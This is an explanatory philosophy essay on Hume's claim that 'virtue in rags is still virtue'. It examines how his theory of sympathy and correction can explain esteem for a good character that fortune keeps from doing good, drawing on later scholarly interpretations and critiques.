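# Virtue in rags: judging character by its usual tendencies rather than by its results

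## What does Hume mean by "virtue in rags"?

"Virtue in rags" is the Scottish philosopher David Hume's (1711–1776) phrase for a good character that bad fortune keeps from doing any good. It comes from the third book of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, published in 1740, where he turns from justice and the other virtues that rest on human conventions to those he thinks do not, such as kindness and generosity. In the section *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, Hume writes that "virtue in rags is still virtue" and claims that a person whose character would ordinarily benefit society keeps our esteem even when accidents have made him useless to everybody.

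Many readers will agree with this line at once. It is worth studying because Hume's own theory seems to imply the opposite. He held that we approve of a quality like kindness because of the good it does to people. To see the difficulty, we need to know the few parts of that theory that bear on the case.

### Approval as a feeling

Rationalist philosophers of the period, such as Samuel Clarke, held that people tell virtue from vice by reason alone, much as they establish that three times three is nine. Hume thought that we use reason only to find out the facts about a person, and that a feeling in the observer then settles whether the character is good or bad. In *Moral distinctions deriv'd from a moral sense*, he argues that to have the sense of virtue is simply to feel a particular kind of satisfaction when contemplating a character. For Hume, this pleasure is itself the approval, not evidence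 from which we infer that the character is good.

Hume holds that moral approval is a particular kind of pleasure. A good wine and a good piece of music both please us, he observes, yet nobody calls the wine harmonious, and the pleasure of considering a character is just as distinct from either. We feel it only when we consider the character in general and set aside our own interest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* gives the example of a student who receives an undeserved "A". She is pleased with the professor, but if she is honest she will not mistake that pleasure for moral approval. Conversely, an enemy's good qualities can harm us and still command our respect. Hume admits that people seldom keep self-interested feelings apart from moral ones.

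### Sympathy and the four sources of approval

Hume uses sympathy to explain why a stranger's character can please us. By sympathy he means the process that turns the idea of another person's feeling into a similar feeling in us. The word covers joy as much as sorrow, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, it is closer to what people now call empathy than to pity.

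In *Of the love of fame*, Hume explains how sympathy works. I see a cheerful face and form an idea of the cheerfulness behind it. For Hume, an idea differs from the feeling it copies only in being fainter. I also always have an extremely lively awareness of myself, and this liveliness spreads to whatever my mind connects with me. The cheerful person resembles me, as all human beings do, and may also be nearby, a relative, or from my country. So my idea of her cheerfulness grows stronger until I feel cheerful myself. The philosopher Geoffrey Sayre-McCord finds it implausible that ideas are just fainter copies of feelings, but he points out in *Hume and Smith on Sympathy, Approbation, and Moral Judgment* that Hume's account of approval can do without this claim. It needs only the modest assumption that thinking of other people's pleasures and pains regularly gives us pleasure or pain.

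Sympathy can start from the causes of a feeling as well as from its outward signs. Hume, writing before anaesthetics, imagines watching assistants lay out the bandages and heat the irons for an operation. The sight fills him with pity and terror before the surgeon begins. In the same way, a well-planned house or a fast ship pleases a spectator who will never own it, because he shares the owner's pleasure in it. A means can please us only if its end does, and the pleasure of a stranger, to whom no interest or friendship ties us, pleases us only through sympathy.

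Hume applies this account of houses to characters. Kindness tends to relieve people in distress; we think of their relief, share in it by sympathy, and so take pleasure in the kindness that produces it. He finds four sources of approval. A quality of mind may be useful to other people, as generosity is, or to the person who has it, as frugality and industry are. Or it may be immediately agreeable to others, as wit is, or to its possessor, as a cheerful temper presumably is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this list as a generalization from experience, not as a definition of virtue. We first find out by feeling which qualities we approve, and then discover that each fits at least one of the four descriptions. Hume gives the most weight to usefulness. He thinks that reflections on what characters and actions tend to bring about have by far the greatest influence on moral judgment,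 and that they fix "all the great lines of our duty".

### Actions as signs

All four sources concern qualities of mind because moral judgment, for Hume, is about a person's lasting dispositions to feel and act in certain ways. Actions matter only as evidence of these dispositions, though they are better evidence than words or even wishes. Hume argues that an action is over in a moment, while love, esteem and blame attach to a person, who lasts, so only something equally lasting in the person can sustain those feelings. If an action did not come from any constant principle in someone's mind, he thinks, it would have no effect on our opinion of them.

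Hume had already argued in *Justice, whether a natural or artificial virtue?* that the "external performance has no merit" and that we attend to it because we cannot look into the mind. We blame a father who neglects his child, for instance, because the neglect shows a lack of natural affection. A person may also perform the right actions without the quality they normally indicate. Someone who feels no gratitude can still do grateful things out of a sense of duty, perhaps hoping to acquire the feeling by practice or to hide from himself that he lacks it.

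The same pages contain an early form of the thought about rags. Suppose we blame a man for failing to do something, then learn that he had the right motive but was prevented by circumstances we didn't know about. According to Hume, we withdraw the blame and esteem him exactly as if he had done the deed. This example is less extreme than his later one, because it involves a single missed action and presumably a man who has acted on his good motives at other times. Hume also leaves open where the esteem comes from, since he had not yet explained the approval of natural virtues by sympathy.

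### The general point of view

Hume himself raises an objection to that explanation. We sympathise more with people near us than with people far away, and more with friends and compatriots than with strangers and foreigners, yet we give the same approval to the same qualities in China as in England. He replies that our feelings do vary, but we keep our verdicts steady by judging characters from a shared standpoint, apart from our own position and interest. He calls such standpoints "general points of view". A diligent and faithful servant whom we see every day may stir more affection in us than Marcus Brutus, the Roman who helped to kill Julius Caesar and whom Hume counts as a great patriot, but we do not conclude that the servant has the better character. We know that we would admire Brutus far more if we stood as close to him. Similarly, we do not call a beautiful face less beautiful when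 we see it from twenty paces away.

The standpoint is roughly that of the people who have dealings with the person we are judging. Hume reasons that every spectator has different interests, so if each judged from his own, no two would agree and they could hardly talk to one another about character. The interests of the person himself and of those connected with him, however, look the same to everybody. Hume calls the adjustment a correction, but admits that our passions often do not follow, and then we correct only our language. Scholars disagree about what gets corrected. In *Hume on Calm Passions, Moral Sentiments, and the “Common Point of View”*, James Chamberlain, a philosopher at the University of Sheffield, argues against the usual reading. He contends that, on Hume's own principles, we feel the same moral approval towards every character of a given kind, near or far, and what varies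 is the warmer, non-moral feeling of love or affection that accompanies it. He concedes that several passages in the *Treatise* seem to say otherwise, and that he does not know what Hume intended there. On both readings, our verdict on Brutus does not depend on how far away he is.

### The dungeon and the desert

Hume's famous sentence about virtue in rags comes in his discussion of a further objection. He says that when a character has a natural tendency to benefit society, we call the person virtuous and take pleasure in considering his character, even if "particular accidents" prevent it from having any effect. We still love a man for such virtue when he is in a dungeon or a desert, where he can no longer exercise it and the world gets nothing from it. By a desert Hume means an empty place, not necessarily a dry one, since a paragraph later he uses the same word for a country with fertile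 soil. Rags suggest a milder misfortune than these, such as that of a generous man with no money to give, the example used in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Rachel Cohon, a Hume scholar, calls the resulting problem the "virtue in rags" objection, a label that Chamberlain adopts. It runs as follows:

1. We approve of useful qualities because we sympathize with the people who benefit from them.
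2. Where nobody benefits, there is nobody's pleasure to sympathize with.
3. The prisoner's good qualities benefit nobody.
4. So we should feel no approval of them.

But we do approve of them, so something in the argument must be wrong. The suspect step is the first, which is the core of Hume's theory. He puts the objection in terms of means and ends. If virtue owes its merit to the good it brings about, then a virtue that fails to bring it about is "only an imperfect means". The goodness of an end can apparently pass only to a means that achieves it.

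The general point of view, as Hume has used it so far, does not remove the difficulty. Brutus's character affected the Romans he lived among, and a modern reader can correct for distance by sympathizing with them. The prisoner in the dungeon has no such people around him. The operating room example does not help much either, because the spectator who feels terror before the first cut expects the cut to come, while someone who contemplates the prisoner may know for certain that he will die in his cell without having helped anyone.

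Hume divides theories that base morals on feeling into two kinds. One traces the feeling to the mere appearance of a character, and the other to reflection on the character's effects on human happiness. Virtue in a dungeon is no problem for the first view, because a man's kindness looks the same wherever he is. Hume thought this view was partly true, for wit and easy manners for example, but he could not use it to explain our approval of kindness without giving up his main claim. He had also argued, a few pages earlier, that because usefulness is enough to explain our approval of justice, a philosopher who finds usefulness in other virtues should look for no further cause. Introducing a special cause for virtue in a dungeon would break that rule.

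The objection affects some of the four sources more than others. A cheerful temper still pleases its possessor in prison, as far as anything can, so a spectator still has someone to sympathize with. But the prisoner's qualities can no longer be useful to others, or agreeable to them if he has no company. Industry and prudence lose most of their use to the prisoner himself. The dungeon is therefore most awkward for the social virtues, which Hume ranks so high.

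### Result, act and disposition

Two doctors who are equally kind and equally skilled can illustrate what Hume is asking us to judge. One practises in a town, while the other is locked in a dungeon where no patient can reach him. The example includes skill because Hume esteems useful abilities as well as good intentions, and kindness without medical knowledge would not make anyone a good doctor.

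We can judge each doctor by his results, his acts or his disposition. The town doctor saves people who would otherwise have died, while the prisoner cures nobody. The town doctor also gets up at night, examines his patients and prescribes for them, and the prisoner does none of this. Judged by results or acts, the town doctor is far better. But by assumption both men have the same disposition, a lasting readiness to notice suffering and relieve it competently. Hume claims that they are equally virtuous because virtue belongs to the disposition.

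People easily confuse an act with its result because fortune often affects only the result. If the town doctor gives the right treatment and the patient dies anyway, most people would find it unfair to blame him, and they might defend him by pointing to what he did. Nobody can defend the prisoner that way, because fortune has taken away his chance to try. Philosophers now discuss both kinds of misfortune under the name of moral luck, and it is possible to excuse the doctor for the death while doubting that the prisoner has earned any praise.

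A person's acts can also fail to match his disposition. A third doctor might treat patients as carefully as the first, and see them recover at the same rate, while caring only about his fees. Hume counts acts only as signs of something in the mind, and here they are misleading signs, so he would rate this doctor's kindness below the prisoner's, although the prisoner has helped no one. Hume would still have to explain how sympathy, which normally depends on somebody's pleasure, could produce that judgment.

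## How does Hume explain approval of virtue that does no good?

Hume answers the objection by denying that a thing has to achieve its purpose to please us. The objector assumes that a means gains merit from its end only if it produces that end, so the prisoner's kindness gains none from the happiness it fails to bring about. Hume gives counterexamples to this assumption and explains them by appealing to the imagination.

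### Empty houses and idle strength

Hume takes his counterexamples from beauty, since he had already argued that a useful object looks beautiful to us because we share its owner's pleasure. A house designed with great judgment pleases us even if we know that no one will ever live in it, which should not happen if the objector's assumption were true. Fertile land in a good climate delights us when we think how happy it would make its inhabitants, even if it has none at present. And we call a strong, well-built man handsome even if he will spend the rest of his life in prison.

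The land is the weakest of these examples, because our pleasure in it might come from hoping that settlers will arrive. Hume rules out this kind of explanation for the house and the strong man by supposing that the house will always stand empty and the man will never leave prison. The strong man also closely resembles the prisoner in the objection, except that Hume gives him a good body rather than a good character.

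Hume thinks an object pleases us if everything is complete "in the object itself", even when some external circumstance is missing. A house without tenants may still be a perfectly good house, whereas a house without a staircase has a fault. Similarly, a kind and skilful doctor in a dungeon lacks only patients, whereas a kind man who knows no medicine lacks something that a doctor needs.

Hume has some evidence against the objection that the empty house simply looks good and that our pleasure in it has nothing to do with its use. In a footnote he quotes Quintilian, a Roman teacher of rhetoric, who observed that a horse with lean flanks is both better looking and faster, and that an athlete whose muscles stand out from exercise is both better looking and better prepared for the contest. Hume's later book on morals adds the example of a ship. To someone who knows about ships, a wide, swelling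 prow looks better than one built with exact geometrical regularity, presumably because he can see that it will sail better. These cases suggest that what we know about an object's use affects how it looks to us. They don't prove that all beauty depends on use, but Hume claims this only of most manufactured things and many natural ones. To answer the objection, he needs only some cases in which an unused means still pleases us because of its end.

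Hume points out a limit to this analogy in the later book. Useful objects arouse a sort of approval, but it is weak and quite unlike what we feel towards a good magistrate, and he attributes talk of the "virtues" of herbs and minerals to a caprice of language. So the empty house cannot show that our feeling about the prisoner is a moral one, but it does show that a means can please us without producing its end, which is all Hume needs here.

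### From a cause to its usual effect

Hume explains this approval by a habit of the imagination. We have often seen kind people relieve others, so the thought of kindness leads us to the thought of relief. This step is so easy that we take it even when something blocks the usual effect. When a character is in every way fitted to benefit society, Hume writes, the imagination passes from cause to effect "without considering that there are still some circumstances wanting". He attributes this to general rules, meaning habits of extending a usual connection to cases where it does not hold.

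Hume writes that general rules create "a species of probability, which sometimes influences the judgment ...". A spectator who approves of the prisoner in the dungeon therefore need not be mistaken about the facts. He can know that the prisoner will never help anyone and still imagine him helping. Hume describes the same split between judgment and imagination in the first book of the *Treatise*, with a man who hangs from a high tower in an iron cage. The man knows from experience that the iron will hold him, but he trembles when he looks down because he associates such depths with falling. Hume also traces prejudice to general rules, which raises the question of whether our approval of the prisoner is any more reasonable than a prejudice, but in this passage he is only explaining why we feel it.

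For Hume, we can sympathize with people who don't exist because sympathy always starts from an idea of a feeling, and the feeling's usual causes are enough to give us that idea. If I watch the town doctor set a broken leg, I don't feel the patient's relief, but I see something that usually causes relief and think of the relief. The prisoner's kindness and skill can give me the same idea, since they are causes of the same sort.

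In the town, however, I believe the relief is real, while in the dungeon I only imagine it. Hume thinks belief differs from imagination mainly in how lively the idea is. He holds that the imagination has passions of its own, which respond to ideas too faint to count as belief, whether or not their objects exist. So the thought of relief can please me in the dungeon too, though less than in the town. Hume can therefore still explain our approval by sympathy, because sympathy requires only an idea of somebody's happiness, even if nobody is actually made happy.

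Hume's wording leaves some doubt about what we imagine. When he discusses the fertile land, he refers to the happiness it *would* give to inhabitants, as if we supposed the obstacle gone and asked what would follow. The philosopher Mark Collier reads him this way in *Hume's Theory of Moral Imagination* (2010), where we praise a benevolent person who cannot act because we share in imagination the pleasures he would produce if he were released. But when Hume turns to character, he describes us as moving to the usual effect without considering the obstacle at all, as if we forgot the dungeon door rather than imagined it open. The two accounts give the same result for most prisoners, but they could differ for a man whose kindness would, for some special reason, do no good even if he were free. Hume does not discuss such a man here.

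### Feelings about things we know are unreal

Hume also uses the example of sentences that are hard to pronounce to show that we can have a genuine feeling about something we know is not happening. Such sentences are unpleasant to hear and even to read silently, because the reader imagines hearing them and enters into the discomfort they would cause a speaker. Nobody is speaking, so Hume grants that this discomfort "is not real". The style still strikes us as harsh because sentences of that kind naturally tend to cause discomfort. Hume considers this similar to a good quality that accidents have kept from influencing society.

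The example concerns something bad, which suggests that Hume's explanation should work for vice too. If a cruel man spends his life in chains and never hurts anyone, we can still condemn him by thinking of the suffering that cruelty usually causes. Hume does not mention this case, but it would be strange if his theory explained our approval of virtue in rags but not our disapproval of vice that does no harm.

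He then uses the same idea to remove an apparent contradiction in his work. His theory of justice assumes that people are generous only to a few others, whereas his theory of moral approval requires them to sympathize with anyone. Collier states the problem as three claims that cannot all be true: sympathy with people's suffering is enough to make us care about them; we cannot condemn a cruel man in a distant country without sympathizing with his victims; and we do condemn him while caring very little about them. Hume's solution is that a feeling must "touch the heart" to control our passions but only needs to reach the imagination to influence our taste. He says a badly planned house may displease him on its owner's behalf, though he would refuse to give a shilling towards rebuilding it.

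Hume applies this to fear as well. A building that looks as if it might collapse is ugly to us even if we are sure it is solid. Our dislike comes from a kind of fear, but it feels quite different from the fear of standing under a wall we really believe is unsafe. Hume thinks the two kinds of feeling are so different that we can have opposite ones at the same time. For example, people can find an enemy city's fortifications beautiful because they are strong, and still wish they were destroyed.

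This helps explain how we can admire the prisoner's character while regretting that it is going to waste. It also explains why someone who esteems a good man in a distant dungeon may do nothing to get him out. On Hume's account, this does not show that the esteem is insincere.

Collier distinguishes two kinds of sympathy. When we see someone in distress, we catch the feeling almost automatically. When we judge people who are far away, we work out how we would feel in their place while remembering that we are not there. He compares this to children who pretend that a banana is a telephone but do not expect anyone to answer. As evidence for the automatic kind, he cites Singer and colleagues (2004), who found similar brain activity in people in pain and people who saw signs that a loved one was in pain. He also cites research which found that imagining another person's situation involves different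 brain areas. These findings support the view that we have both abilities, but they don't show which one people use when they judge a character, and Collier cites no experiment about a good person whom circumstances keep from acting.

The man in the iron cage is a difficulty for this account because he is not pretending and his fear is strong. Collier answers that the sight of the ground makes the idea of falling unusually lively. Someone thinking about the prisoner sees nothing comparable, since there are no patients to look at. So Collier would expect the approval that the imagination produces by itself to be rather faint.

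### Separating fortune from disposition

If our approval of the prisoner is faint, we should apparently think less of him than of the town doctor. Hume admits that we feel differently about them. When a good disposition has good fortune and actually benefits society, it gives the spectator a stronger pleasure and a livelier sympathy. Yet he denies that we call it more virtuous or say that we esteem it more. We know that a change of fortune could make it powerless, so we separate the fortune from the disposition "as much as possible".

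Suppose soldiers arrest the town doctor tonight and lock him in a cell. Tomorrow he will be as kind and skilful as he is today, but he will have no patients, so anyone who judged him by his usefulness would have to think much less of him. To judge his character, we have to set aside the part of our pleasure in him that depended on his being free.

Hume says that "the case is the same" as when we correct for distance, but the resemblance is incomplete. Distance affects our feelings because of where *we* are, so spectators in different places would disagree. Bad fortune, however, belongs to the situation of the person we are judging. The prisoner has no patients from anybody's point of view, so all spectators could agree that the town doctor was the better man and talk about it without confusion. The need for a common language, which Hume uses to explain why we correct for distance, does not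 seem to explain why we correct for fortune.

Hume's view that moral judgment is about lasting qualities of mind explains this approval better. A man can lose his wealth overnight because wealth depends on events. But if we think of virtue as something lasting in a person, we will not accept that he can lose it overnight because a locked door keeps him from acting on it. So Hume seems to need this view, as well as the general point of view, to correct for fortune.

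Hume admits that the passions "do not always follow our corrections", but he thinks the corrections are enough to regulate our abstract notions, and that we consider only the corrections when we make general statements about how virtuous someone is. A man whose child the town doctor has cured will probably always love that doctor more, but on Hume's view he can still judge the two doctors equal. If Chamberlain is right that in the case of Brutus moral approval remains constant and only a warmer affection varies, one could perhaps read this case the same way. But here Hume speaks of a "stronger pleasure" without saying which kind he means.

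### The two doctors again

Hume therefore uses the imagination to explain why we approve of the prisoner at all, and correction to explain why we rate him as highly as the town doctor. We can see the difference by supposing that a visitor knows both men well but has only imagination or only correction to rely on.

If she relied on imagination alone, she would think of the people each doctor's kindness and skill tend to cure. In the town, she would also believe that these cures were happening, and she might meet the patients. She would approve of both doctors, but more strongly of the free one, and nothing would stop her from concluding that he was the better man.

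If she only corrected for luck, she would give the town doctor no credit for his cures, since he would have cured nobody in a dungeon. She would then judge the two doctors equally. But if she could take pleasure in kindness only when it actually helped someone, she would approve of neither. So correcting for luck does not explain why she approves of them.

Together, these explanations show how the visitor can judge the prisoner and the town doctor equally virtuous, as Hume wants. She feels some approval of the prisoner because she imagines the usual effects of his character. She feels more for the town doctor, notices that the extra pleasure comes from his luck, and leaves it out of her verdict. Hume does not say whether she imagines the prisoner with patients or the town doctor without them, though either would lead to the same verdict. His comparison with distance suggests the first, because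 we correct our opinion of Brutus by thinking how much we would admire him if we were closer. His phrase about separating fortune from disposition suggests the second.

Hume can also explain why the prisoner should rank above the doctor who treats his patients well only for the fees. The doctor's patients recover, and the visitor may sympathize with them much more vividly than with people she only imagines. But her pleasure has to attach to some quality in the doctor. She can admire his skill, which is useful wherever he goes. But when she thinks of what a love of fees usually does for the sick, she thinks of people who get help only if they can pay, and it is partly luck that his own patients can. Kindness doesn't depend on whether the sick can pay, so the prisoner's motive has the better tendency, even though it has no effects.

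### The peach tree

In 1751 Hume published a shorter and more readable account of his moral theory, *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*. In the section "Why Utility pleases", he returns to good people whom fortune prevents from being useful, but only in a note.

The note belongs to a paragraph on correcting for distance. Hume now compares this correction with the way we judge size by eye. An object twice as far away makes an image half as large on the eye, but we take it to be the same size because we know the image would grow if we went closer.

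In the note Hume says that our general moral judgments consider only the tendencies of actions and characters, not their "real accidental consequences". He compares a virtuous man whose position in life makes him really useful to society with a man who has only good intentions and benevolent feelings. Hume concedes that we can't help having a greater regard for the useful man, but says that "by an easy and necessary effort of thought" we separate the character from the fortune and give both men the same general praise. As in the *Treatise*, judgment only partly corrects the feeling.

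Hume then says that we call one peach tree better than another surely because it produces more or better fruit. But he thinks we would praise it just as much if snails or vermin had destroyed the peaches before they were ripe. Echoing a saying from the Gospels, he suggests that in morals too the tree is known by its fruit, and that in both cases we can easily distinguish nature from accident.

Nobody would care which peach tree was better if people did not like peaches, so a tree's value depends on the fruit it usually bears. Vermin can spoil this year's crop without making the tree a worse kind of tree, and a gardener who dug it up because of them would be making a mistake.

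However, the example is a fairly weak answer to the objection about the dungeon, because Hume considers only a tree that bore peaches that were later destroyed. That tree is like a doctor who gives the right treatment but loses the patient, and few people would deny the doctor's merit. The prisoner is like a tree that never had the chance to bear fruit. It is less obvious that we would call such a tree better than its neighbours, or how we would find out that it was.

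### What the later book leaves out

In the note on the peach tree, Hume keeps his account of correction but drops his appeal to the imagination. He leaves out the examples of the empty house and the strong man in prison, and he does not mention passions that belong to the imagination and need no belief. The example of silent reading appears elsewhere in the section, but Hume uses it there to illustrate how delicate sympathy is and does not connect it with virtue that fortune has prevented from doing good.

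Hume had not given up general rules. In an earlier section of the same book, he uses them to explain why people apply the rules of chastity to women too old to have children, although he thinks those rules exist because they are useful to families with children. He adds that we often extend rules beyond their original purpose in matters of taste and sentiment. So he could have explained our approval of the man with only good intentions in the same way, but he chose not to, or perhaps thought that the explanation did not belong in a note.

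A passage a few pages before the note may explain the change. Hume is arguing against philosophers who say that all moral approval comes from self-interest, and who therefore have trouble explaining why we admire people who lived long ago and can do nothing for us. They could reply that we imagine ourselves living then and enjoying the benefits. Hume calls this a weak subterfuge, because he cannot conceive how a real feeling could arise from "a known imaginary interest". He admits that a man at the edge of a precipice trembles at an imaginary danger. But custom soon cures him of such false terrors, whereas practice in judging characters makes our moral feelings finer.

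This argument causes trouble for the *Treatise*, where Hume compares our approval of the prisoner to the painful feeling that harsh prose gives a silent reader, even though the discomfort behind that feeling is not real. If false impressions lose their power with experience, and we approve of the prisoner only because our imagination overlooks his chains, then people experienced in judging character should gradually stop approving of men like him. Hume plainly doesn't think they do.

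Scholars disagree about how serious the conflict is. Collier sees none. He uses the passage to support the *Treatise*, since Hume assumes in both books that people remember who they are when they imagine being somewhere else. On Collier's reading, Hume never claimed in the *Treatise* that this sort of imagining does much to change how we feel about people. The passage is also about the reader's *own* imagined benefit, while Hume's reply about the dungeon concerns benefits to other people. One can reject the selfish theory and still think that the idea of somebody else's relief gives us pleasure.

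Peter Millican (2020), in *The Relation between Hume's Two Enquiries*, finds a deeper change. He suggests that this passage, and a similar one in the next section, may amount to an open renunciation of the earlier account of sympathy. In the *Treatise*, Hume explains our concern for others by sympathy, and then explains how sympathy works. In the *Enquiry* he says that it is needless to ask why we have humanity, or fellow-feeling with others, since every explanation must stop somewhere. Millican also counted the paragraphs in which each word occurs:

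| Paragraphs mentioning | *Treatise*, Books 2 and 3 | *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* |
|---|---|---|
| "sympathy" | 85 | 22 |
| "humanity" | 7 | 48 |

The counts show that Hume's vocabulary changed, and his refusal to explain humanity shows that some of his theory did too. It is harder to say whether he meant to reject the earlier theory. Millican's interpretation depends on his view that the *Treatise* starts from the assumption that people are moved by their own pleasure and pain, which he acknowledges is controversial. In 2012 Millican had written that the two works had the same overall moral theory. *Why Utility Pleases* (2021), a commentary that shares the title of Hume's section, also raises the question of whether Hume substantially revised his theory, because nothing in the *Treatise* corresponds directly to that section.

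Hume's statements do not settle the matter. In a notice printed in the posthumous edition of 1777, he called the *Treatise* a "juvenile work" and asked readers to take only his later writings as a statement of his philosophy. But the same notice says that most of their principles and reasonings had already appeared in the *Treatise*, and that he had corrected some negligence in the reasoning and more in the expression. Either remark could apply to the example of the empty house.

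The later theory gives Hume a simpler reply to the objection. In an appendix to *Sources of Morals* on the roles of reason and feeling, he says that we learn by reason what actions tend to bring about, and that humanity makes us prefer the tendencies that are useful to people. We can know by reason that kindness tends to relieve suffering whether or not this kind man is in prison, so we need not imagine anyone for him to help. In *Why Utility pleases*, Hume also requires less of a means than the objector did. He says it is a contradiction for something to please us as a means if we are wholly indifferent to its end. We are not indifferent to the relief of suffering, even when the prisoner cannot provide it.

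But two paragraphs earlier Hume had asked whose interest makes useful qualities agreeable to us, and answered that it must be that of the people whom the character or action serves. The prisoner's character serves nobody. Hume does not explain why humanity, which is a concern for people's happiness, should lead us to approve of a kind disposition when we know it will make no one happy. In the *Treatise* he could say that our imagination goes on to the usual effect regardless. In the *Enquiry* he relies on the comparison with a peach tree and on the claim that we can easily tell nature from accident.

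## What could justify praising virtue that does no good?

Hume's account of the imagination and of correction for fortune explains how people come to esteem the prisoner as highly as the town doctor, but not whether they ought to, since people also acquire bad habits. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard raises this kind of question in *The Sources of Normativity*, lectures she gave in 1992. She asks what right moral concepts have to give laws to us, and thinks the question becomes urgent when morality requires something hard. It is easy to think well of a man in a dungeon, but harder to tell the doctor who saved your child that a prisoner who cures nobody is his equal.

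Hume himself gives a reason to distrust the habit. He explains our approval of the prisoner by general rules, and in the first book of the *Treatise* he had already blamed general rules for prejudice.

### The same habit in a prejudice

Hume's examples in *Of Unphilosophical Probability* are the beliefs that an Irishman cannot be witty and that a Frenchman cannot have solid judgment. People who believe this still think an Irishman is a dunce even when his conversation is plainly agreeable. Hume attributes this to custom. A habit is strongest in cases exactly like past ones and weaker in cases that only resemble them, so a man used to eating peaches will make do with melons. Most causes also come with circumstances that contribute nothing to the effect. If these are numerous and have often accompanied the real cause, they can make us think of the effect even when the real cause is missing.

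The person who esteems the prisoner seems to do something similar. He knows the prisoner will help nobody, but responds to him as he would to kind people who do help. We also can't assume that the rules at work in morals are of a better kind. Chamberlain, in *Hume's "General Rules"*, points out that Hume never explains what he means by "general rules", although he clearly thinks they influence many of our beliefs, passions and moral judgments.

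Hume answers that we use some general rules to correct others. Experience teaches us rules for judging causes. For instance, if an effect can occur without a certain circumstance, that circumstance is no part of the cause, however often we have seen the two together. When we compare what our imagination has done with these more reliable rules, we see that it has gone wrong. Hume thinks that ordinary people mostly follow their first impulse and wise people follow their later reflection. He admits that this will please sceptics, because following general rules is a poor way of reasoning, yet we can correct it only by following general rules.

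Hickerson (2013), in *What the Wise Ought Believe*, concludes from this that being wise must be partly voluntary because it depends on reflection. If so, we can reasonably blame people who never review their prejudices. Hume is an uncomfortable example. Noorloos, in *Hume on Structural Prejudices (Including His Own)*, compares Hume's theory of prejudice with his own racist attitudes.

The review gives us reason to drop the belief about Irishmen. There are witty Irishmen and dull Englishmen, so being Irish is not what makes a man dull. The review also gives us reason not to expect the prisoner to cure people, because a doctor needs patients as well as kindness and skill. But it gives us no reason to doubt that he has qualities that relieve the sick when he can reach them, and esteeming him requires no other belief about the facts.

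A passage in Hume's *Essays, Moral, Political, and Literary* suggests a subtler objection. Hume says that sensible people condemn sweeping judgments of nations but still expect certain qualities to be more common in one nation than in another. They expect more wit from a Frenchman than from a Spaniard, for example, though Cervantes was born in Spain. But anyone who has read *Don Quixote* will drop that expectation when judging Cervantes. Similarly, someone who knows the prisoner's situation seems to have no reason to keep judging him by what kind people usually achieve.

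I think the usual connection plays a different role in each case. A man's nationality is at best weak evidence of how witty he is, and his books are much better evidence. With the prisoner, we suppose we already know he is kind. The usual effects of kindness are our reason for valuing it, not our evidence that he has it, so learning about the dungeon does not make them irrelevant. Someone could still insist that a quality is worth only what it achieves in the particular case, but that would be a disagreement with Hume about value rather than a charge of prejudice.

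Our esteem for the prisoner, then, need not involve any mistake about the facts. That doesn't justify the habit behind it, and Hume may not have been trying to justify it. Scholars have asked whether the general point of view justifies moral judgments or only explains how people make them, as Wallace notes in *Hume on Regulating Belief and Moral Sentiment* (2002). In *On Why Hume's "General Point of View" Isn't Ideal–and Shouldn't Be* (1994), Sayre-McCord treats Hume as doing both. He sees a risk in this, because any widespread moral view that a theory explains is probably one that many of us find inadequate. But he hopes that whatever explains our moral views might also justify them in our own eyes. He credits Korsgaard with describing this as "reflective endorsement", which means roughly that a practice has authority over us if we still approve of it once we understand how it works. What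 could a person who understood the habit say in its favour?

### A standard that people can share

Hume argues that we need the general point of view because people who judged only from their separate positions would contradict one another. Sayre-McCord defends a version of this argument against the common reading that Hume's standard is the response of an Ideal Observer, an imaginary spectator who is perfectly impartial and knows all the effects of a character on everyone. He thinks Hume's spectator is more ordinary, and considers only the person being judged and the "narrow circle" of people connected with that person. He also thinks that if we each tried to estimate what an Ideal Observer would feel, our disagreements about a character's actual effects on everyone would be virtually certain to reappear in our estimates.

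When the actual effects of someone's character are hard to trace, we have a reason to judge it by its usual tendencies. Suppose that the town doctor saves a man who later ruins his family, while the death of another patient alerts the town to a poisoned well. To add up the effects of the doctor's kindness, we would have to follow every consequence, and the total might keep changing long after he died. People already know, more or less, what kindness usually does. The philosopher Simon Blackburn suggested to Sayre-McCord that even an Ideal Observer might respond to the consequences of a type of character and ignore those of the particular person. Sayre-McCord considers this a significant departure from the standard theories, but one that would make the Ideal Observer's verdict more accessible.

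Limited information doesn't justify praising the prisoner, however. His results are easier to establish than anyone's, because he cures no one. The town doctor's cures are also fairly public, and the town could keep a register of them, but nobody can observe his kindness directly. *Stability and Partiality in Hume's Moral Philosophy* (2018) describes sympathy, once reflection has corrected it, as a reliable guide to moral appraisal. If "reliable" means only that sympathy gives everyone the same steady answer, a register of cures might be even more reliable.

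People don't always agree about tendencies either. Sayre-McCord points out that almost everyone values the virtues in general, but that what one person considers brave, another considers foolhardy.

A verdict on someone's disposition has the advantage that it still holds when his circumstances change. If soldiers release the prisoner next year and a village needs a doctor, the villagers will want to know what he is like, and the number of patients he cured in his cell will mislead them. So they have good reason to keep a word for his kindness. But they could use the word without admiring him, as a merchant might note that a ship idle in harbour is seaworthy. The need for a shared and lasting description justifies calling the prisoner kind, but it doesn't give us a reason to esteem him.

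Korsgaard rejects Hume's argument from contradictions. In *The General Point of View* (first published in 1999), she argues that, on his account, we make no moral judgments until we take up the general point of view, so there are no contradictions between moral judgments for it to remove. Sayre-McCord agrees that strict contradictions arise only among people who already have a regulated moral language, but he thinks people have conflicts before that. For example, sympathy with my child may lead me to object to how you treat him, when you are acting out of sympathy with yours. Neither of us is being selfish, but we still need some way to settle the matter.

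Korsgaard's alternative does not depend on how much anyone knows about results. She proposes that we take up the general point of view to see people as agents with characters, and so as possible objects of love. On this reading, approval is a calm love of character that sets a standard for other kinds of love. Character is a form of causality, which we construct from the general point of view.

If Korsgaard is right, a visitor who ranks the two doctors by their cures has compared a place with patients to a place without them, and has not yet judged the doctors. Her argument supports Hume better than the need for agreement does, because it gives a reason to leave fortune out even when everyone agrees about the results. But it will persuade only people who already want to judge character. A town council may just want to thank whoever ended an epidemic, and Korsgaard's argument doesn't show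 that the council would be wrong to thank the town doctor and leave out the imprisoned one.

### Praise as encouragement

Praise also affects how people behave. If the town esteemed only doctors whose patients recovered, a doctor who cared about his reputation would avoid the sickest people, and one who treated them anyway would lose esteem. If the town esteems kindness and skill instead, his reputation gives him no reason to turn anyone away. Similarly, a young person may know that illness, poverty or prison could one day stop her from helping anybody. She has more encouragement to become kind if people would still esteem her kindness then.

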